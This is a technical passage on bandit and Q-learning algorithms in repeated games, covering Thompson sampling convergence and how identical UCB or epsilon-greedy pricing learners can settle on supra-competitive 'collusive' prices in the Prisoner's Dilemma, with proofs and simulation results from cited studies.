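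The evidence for Nash-TS is stronger but depends on the equilibrium. Abe and colleagues show that the expected gap is about $\Lambda/\sqrt t$ in rounds where the drawn payoffs inside the equilibrium supports are accurate and the players use the equilibrium of that part of the table. Their proof bounds the expected total number of other rounds, but not the probability that any particular round is one of them.

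If the equilibrium is fully mixed, the expected number of other rounds is finite, so their probability tends to zero, and so does the expected gap of the current strategies. A guarantee for every round is also plausible here, because the players visit each cell in a fixed fraction of the rounds, so draws with errors much larger than $\sqrt{\ln t/t}$ should eventually stop.

If some actions lie outside the supports, the expected number of bad rounds can grow like $\ln T$. That bound alone would allow a bad round at every power of two, but the expected gap probably still tends to zero, because the players keep returning to the cells that matter and the draws become more accurate. The current strategies never settle down completely, since bad rounds become rarer but do not stop. In a pure game with two actions each, payoff differences of 0.1 and $\sigma=1/5$, a cumulative gap that grows at the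 lower bound of $1.6\ln T$ corresponds to about 37 wrong choices between rounds 100,000 and 1,000,000.

This is partly a consequence of keeping expected regret low. An algorithm that eliminates bad arms can guarantee good play in every round with 95% probability, but in the other 5% of runs it may permanently drop the best arm and lose a constant amount per round. A learner must keep retesting arms that look bad to keep expected regret sublinear at all horizons. Liu and colleagues note that no bandit algorithm can combine sublinear expected regret at all horizons with a high-probability guarantee for every round.

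An opponent who knows the past data but not the current draw faces somewhat better strategies than these gaps suggest. It can anticipate only the average strategies over all possible draws, so the new sampling error cancels to first order and only the error in the averages remains. In a fully mixed game, this reduces the expected gap by about 30%, to roughly $\Lambda/\sqrt{2t}$.

Naive learners have no comparable result. Naive UCB1 almost never randomises, so the strategies it currently plays cannot approach a mixed equilibrium. Naive Thompson sampling does randomise, but it does not observe the opponent's actions, so the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues applies to it. Even if it converges, its expected gap cannot shrink faster than $t^{-1/3}$ across all 2×2 games.

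## Learners that track only their own payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma

If payoffs have no noise, two identical naive UCB learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma settle on mutual cooperation, which gives them the highest joint payoff, although each could earn more by defecting alone. Both earn more than they would at the Nash equilibrium, which is impossible in a zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss.

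*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) presents the game as two sellers choosing prices. Each cell lists the first seller's payoff, then the second's, with $1>\beta>\gamma>0$.

| | Second seller: high | Second seller: low |
|---|---|---|
| First seller: high | $\beta,\ \beta$ | $0,\ 1$ |
| First seller: low | $1,\ 0$ | $\gamma,\ \gamma$ |

Each seller earns more by choosing low, whatever the other does, since $1>\beta$ and $\gamma>0$. Both choosing low is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, even though both sellers would earn more if they both chose high. If both chose high, either could gain $1-\beta$ by undercutting the other.

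### Why identical learners end at mutual high

Suppose both players use the same deterministic rule, which depends only on the average payoff and the number of plays of each action. Both start without data, so they choose the same action, receive the same payoff and enter the next round with the same data. They therefore choose the same action in every round, so high always yields $\beta$ and low always yields $\gamma$, exactly as in a bandit with two fixed-payoff arms where high is the better arm.

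As in biased rock-paper-scissors, the learners receive only the payoffs on the diagonal of the table. Here those payoffs differ, so the learners settle on the action with the larger payoff. With $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.6$, two UCB1 learners choose low in only about 500 of the first 100,000 rounds.

Random tie-breaking does not prevent this outcome. Douglas and colleagues prove it for a version of UCB whose index is

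$$\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n_i}},$$

where $\delta$ is a constant and a smaller $\delta$ means a larger bonus. If both players use the same $\delta<e^{-\gamma^2/2}$, then from some round on, high has the larger average payoff for both of them.

In the proof, each player tries both actions once in the first two rounds, in random order. If they choose the same order, their data are identical after two rounds. If they choose opposite orders, each receives 0 from playing high and 1 from playing low, so their data are again identical. From the third round on, they choose the same action unless a later exact tie occurs.

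After a mismatched start, high looks bad to both learners. As they play low together, the average payoff of low falls from 1 towards $\gamma$ and its bonus shrinks, so its index also approaches $\gamma$. The index of high stays at $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$ until they play it again. They return to high if this number exceeds $\gamma$, which is the condition on $\delta$. From then on, high gives each learner $\beta$ every time they play it. After $k$ such rounds its average is $k\beta/(k+1)$, and the condition for playing it again is easier to meet than the first.

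The condition is mild, since for $\gamma=0.6$ it allows any $\delta$ below 0.835 and a typical choice would be 0.05. With $\delta=0.9$, however, the bonus after one play is only 0.46, and players who start with different choices would choose low forever. UCB1 needs no such condition because its bonus grows with time. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, proved that two UCB1 sellers with noiseless payoffs make the same choice from the third round on, and that the fraction of rounds in which they choose low goes to zero.

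### How much matching it takes

Players need not match in every round for high to look better. Let $\xi_H$ be the fraction of a player's high rounds in which the other player also chose high, and $\xi_L$ the fraction of its low rounds in which the other also chose low. Douglas and colleagues call these fractions synchronicity. The player's average payoffs are

$$\hat\mu_H=\beta\,\xi_H,\qquad \hat\mu_L=\gamma\,\xi_L+(1-\xi_L),$$

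so high has the larger average exactly when

$$\beta\,\xi_H+(1-\gamma)\,\xi_L>1 .$$

Two histories with $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.25$ show that the total number of matches does not determine the outcome. In each history, the players match in ten of twelve rounds, and both players have the same averages.

| Both high | Only first high | Only second high | Both low | $\xi_H$ | $\xi_L$ | Left side of the condition | Average of high | Average of low |
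|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.42 | 0.375 |

With ten rounds of mutual high, each player has tried low only once, against high, and got a payoff of 1. With five rounds of mutual low, each player has mostly played low against low, which makes low look worse than high.

If the players choose independently and the opponent chooses high with frequency $q$, then $\xi_H=q$ and $\xi_L=1-q$ in the long run. The left side of the condition is an average of $\beta$ and $1-\gamma$, both below 1, so low always looks better. With perfect matching, the left side is $1+\beta-\gamma$, which always exceeds 1. Between these extremes, whether the condition holds also depends on the payoffs. If $\xi_H$ and $\xi_L$ are equal, the condition requires them to exceed $1/(1+\beta-\gamma)$, which is 0.83 for $\beta=0.8$ and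 $\gamma=0.6$ but only 0.56 for $\beta=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.1$.

### Learners that never stop randomising

Epsilon-greedy chooses an action uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise plays the action with the higher average payoff. Douglas and colleagues state that two such learners with constant $\varepsilon$ always end up preferring low.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.6$, each player chooses high with probability 0.95 while both prefer it. High then earns 0.76 on average and low earns 0.98, so low eventually overtakes high. While both prefer low, high earns an average of 0.04 and low earns 0.62, so the preference for low can last. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the players ended up preferring low.

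The proof has a gap because it treats each combination of preferences as if it lasted indefinitely. When both players switch from high to low, the average of low falls quickly towards 0.62, while the average of high stays near 0.76 for some time because they now rarely play high. Both could then return to high, and the proof does not rule out that they keep switching between the two.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found this cycle in Q-learning. Their learners keep one estimate of long-run value per action and have no memory of past rounds. After each round, a learner moves its estimate for the action it played a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest payoff plus the discounted value of its best action. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and large $\beta$, the players chose high most of the time, with irregular spells of low.

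Each learner explores independently, but their estimates become correlated because both depend on the same pairs of actions. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Their games have $\gamma=1-\beta$ after rescaling. In a continuous-time approximation where both players start with the same estimates, lasting cooperation is possible only if

$$\varepsilon<1-\sqrt{\gamma/\beta},$$

and even then it depends on the initial estimates. For $\beta=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the limit is 2/3.

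The cycle arises because players update the estimate of a rarely played action slowly. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cycle disappears if players update all their estimates at the same speed, for instance because they see what the other action would have earned. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that estimate demand and then set the price that seems best. It likewise finds that prices can become correlated when the sellers explore independently.

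The epsilon-greedy learners of Douglas and colleagues weight all past payoffs equally, so each payoff has less effect on the average as more accumulate. This probably makes the cycle harder to sustain, because small differences between the players' averages can then cause them to switch many rounds apart. Hansen and colleagues also found that epsilon-greedy sellers with equally weighted averages stayed close to the equilibrium price in simulated price competition over two million rounds. The evidence for the claim is therefore good, although the proof is incomplete.

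A learning rule can keep randomizing and still fail to reach equilibrium. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, both players choose high with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd rounds. They draw independently in each round, but their probabilities rise and fall together, so their actions are positively correlated across rounds. With $\beta=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the average payoff is 0.74 in rounds where a player chooses high and 0.57 in rounds where that player chooses low. If both players' probabilities instead settle at fixed values, the correlation disappears in the long run and low has the higher average payoff.

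### Learners whose randomness fades

If players stop exploring, a chance pattern in their early data can determine their actions permanently. The simplest such learner chooses at random for a fixed number of rounds, then commits to the action with the higher average payoff. For $\beta=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.1$, Douglas and colleagues' normal approximation gives a probability of about 13% that both players commit to high after 100 rounds of exploration, and about 1.3% after 400. For $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.6$, the probability is negligible after 100 rounds, because high would have the higher average only with a much larger share of lucky matches.

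More exploration does not have this effect when randomness fades gradually. Douglas and colleagues simulated epsilon-greedy learners with $\varepsilon_t=\eta^t$ for 10,000 rounds, with 30 runs for each combination of payoffs. For $\eta$ close to 1, the players usually ended up preferring high if $\gamma$ was below about $\beta/4$, and low otherwise.

The factor of 1/4 comes from the early rounds. Almost all choices are random at first, so low has the higher average payoff and both players begin to favour it. From then on they play high only when exploring, and usually meet low. With $\eta=0.999$, a player who keeps preferring low can expect about 125 rounds of mutual high and 375 rounds in which it alone chooses high, so its average payoff from high ends near $\beta/4$. Low mostly meets low, and its average payoff falls towards $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is smaller than $\beta/4$, high eventually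 has the higher average.

With $\beta=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.1$, for example, high ends near 0.225 while low falls towards 0.1. With $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.6$, the figures are 0.2 and 0.6, so the players stay with low. The calculation follows only one player and assumes the other's data look similar, but its prediction matches the simulations well.

### Thompson sampling

Douglas and colleagues left Thompson sampling out of their analysis because it needs a prior. They classify it as a rule whose randomness fades. But unlike the two rules they studied, which make only a limited number of random choices, a Thompson sampler with normal posteriors tries every action infinitely often.

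The argument about naive Thompson samplers in zero-sum games therefore applies here too. If both players' probabilities settle, they settle at an equilibrium, which in this game is mutual low. The argument does not rule out endless cycles like those of the Q-learners.

Experiments suggest that most of these learners end up near equilibrium. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested UCB, Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and Exp3 in five pricing games where each seller chose from 21 prices. They ran each setting ten times, for 250,000 rounds per run. Pairs of Thompson samplers, epsilon-greedy learners or Exp3 learners ended near the equilibrium price. Only pairs of UCB learners stayed clearly above it, and their prices varied widely between runs.

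### Unlike learners

Bichler and colleagues also paired each rule with the others. Prices ended close to equilibrium in every pair, and were slightly above it only when UCB played against epsilon-greedy. One player's random choices are enough to disrupt the matching, even if the other player is deterministic.

Two different UCB learners are less reliable. Douglas and colleagues ran 73,000 games of 10,000 rounds each, with random payoffs and a separate random $\delta$ for each player. In 41.3% of the games, both players ended up preferring high. A small change in the payoffs or in $\delta$ could reverse the outcome, with no clear pattern.

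In another 71,000 games, both players used the same $\delta$, but one started up to 99 rounds before the other. While alone, the early player earned $2\beta$ for high and $2\gamma$ for low, as if it served the whole market. Both players ended up preferring high in 37.7% of these games. This share varied little with the length of the head start, from 38.6% for head starts of under 20 rounds to 36.0% for those of 80 or more.

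These percentages depend on how Douglas and colleagues drew the parameters, so they do not estimate how often real sellers would end up at high prices. They do show that, at least without noise, the learners do not need identical data to reach this outcome. They can still match often enough with random tie-breaking, small differences in exploration or different starting times.

### UCB pricing with noisy payoffs

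Noise is more disruptive because it gives the players different data in every round. Hansen and colleagues measured its effect with two sellers who have no production costs. At price $p$, against a rival's price $p'$, a seller's demand is

$$0.48-0.9\,p+0.6\,p' .$$

The equilibrium price is 0.40, and the price that maximises joint profit is 0.80. If the sellers could choose only between these two prices, dividing all profits by 0.24 would give exactly the Prisoner's Dilemma with $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.6$.

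In the simulations, each seller chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00 and observed only its own profit plus noise. The sellers used a version of UCB that adjusts the bonus to the observed variance and permanently drops prices that look clearly inferior. The table shows results from the last 1,000 of two million rounds, with 500 runs per noise level. The noise was uniform within the range given.

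| Noise in each profit | Median price | Runs in which the two prices were within one cent |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 0.47 | 3% |
| ±5 | 0.45 | 4% |
| ±2.5 | 0.48 | 7% |
| ±1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| ±0.4 | 0.70 | 54% |
| ±0.2 | 0.74 | 64% |
| ±0.1 | 0.75 | 69% |

Less noise led to higher and more closely matched prices, but the noise did not have to be tiny. Noise of ±0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.058, larger than the 0.048 difference between a seller's profit at the joint optimum and at equilibrium. Prices can therefore stay high even when sellers learn little from a single round about which price is better, provided they have many rounds to average out the noise.

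Hansen and colleagues use the two-price game to explain the effect of heavy noise. The sellers' early choices are nearly independent, so both learn that the low price is better. Later, noise makes them try the high price at different times. Each seller that tries it earns 0 because the other is charging the low price, so its average payoff for the high price falls further. Hansen and colleagues leave open how much noise is needed for this to happen reliably.

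Two further experiments support the idea that matching raises prices. When one seller used UCB and the other copied its price in the same round, the median price rose to between 0.65 and 0.80 at every noise level, about the same as when one learner set both prices. When both sellers used epsilon-greedy, the median was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

Douglas and colleagues found a similar pattern when sellers chose among 100 prices between 0 and 10, with an equilibrium price of 3. Without noise, two UCB sellers learned to charge the maximum, but with noise their prices were generally lower and more scattered. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, likewise found that separate random shocks to each player's payoffs make it harder for Q-learners to return to cooperation together. Bichler and colleagues found that UCB prices were much closer to equilibrium with more than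 three sellers.

### Cooperation without threats

In repeated games, players can sustain an outcome where both play high by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts. Both playing high is then part of an equilibrium of the repeated game, although it is not an equilibrium of a single round. A learner must remember past actions to make such a threat.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give Q-learners a memory of one round. They prove that, with suitable initial estimates, two copies sharing the same estimates can learn a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. It chooses high if both players chose the same action in the previous round, and low otherwise. A player who undercuts earns 1 instead of $\beta$, then $\gamma$ instead of $\beta$ in the next round, after which both return to high. Undercutting does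 not pay if the players weight the next round by a discount factor above

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\beta-\gamma}.$$

For $\beta=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the threshold discount factor is 0.125. For $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.6$, it is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The harsher threat of playing low forever after any undercutting would still work for discount factors above 1/2. Two identical UCB1 learners reach mutual high in this game without any such threat.

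Their cooperation is easy to exploit. Suppose two UCB1 learners with $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.6$ have played mutual high 90,000 times, and one is then replaced by a player who always chooses low. By a rough calculation, the remaining learner chooses high about 20,000 more times before it mostly switches to low. The newcomer earns 1 instead of 0.8 in each of those rounds. The learner switches because its average payoff from high has fallen, but it does so much too slowly to deter undercutting.

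*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) attributes high prices that arise from a misspecified model to statistical mistakes rather than to learned strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action. The learner makes the same mistake as in biased rock-paper-scissors. Its average payoff from low was $\gamma$ only because the opponent also chose low in those rounds, and low would have earned 1 against an opponent choosing high.

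External regret measures this mistake. In every round where a player chooses high, low would have earned it $1-\beta$ more if the opponent chose high, or $\gamma$ more if the opponent chose low. Each player's external regret therefore grows by $1-\beta$ per round at mutual high, and a player with small external regret can choose high only rarely. With $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.6$, each play of high adds at least 0.2 to the regret against always playing low. Exp3's regret bound for 100,000 rounds is about 980, so it chooses high at most about 4,900 times on average, whatever the opponent does.

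The UCB1 learners fail and the Exp3 learners succeed when judged by equilibrium or external regret. But over a long run, two identical UCB1 learners each earn about 0.8 per round in this game, while two Exp3 learners each earn about 0.6.
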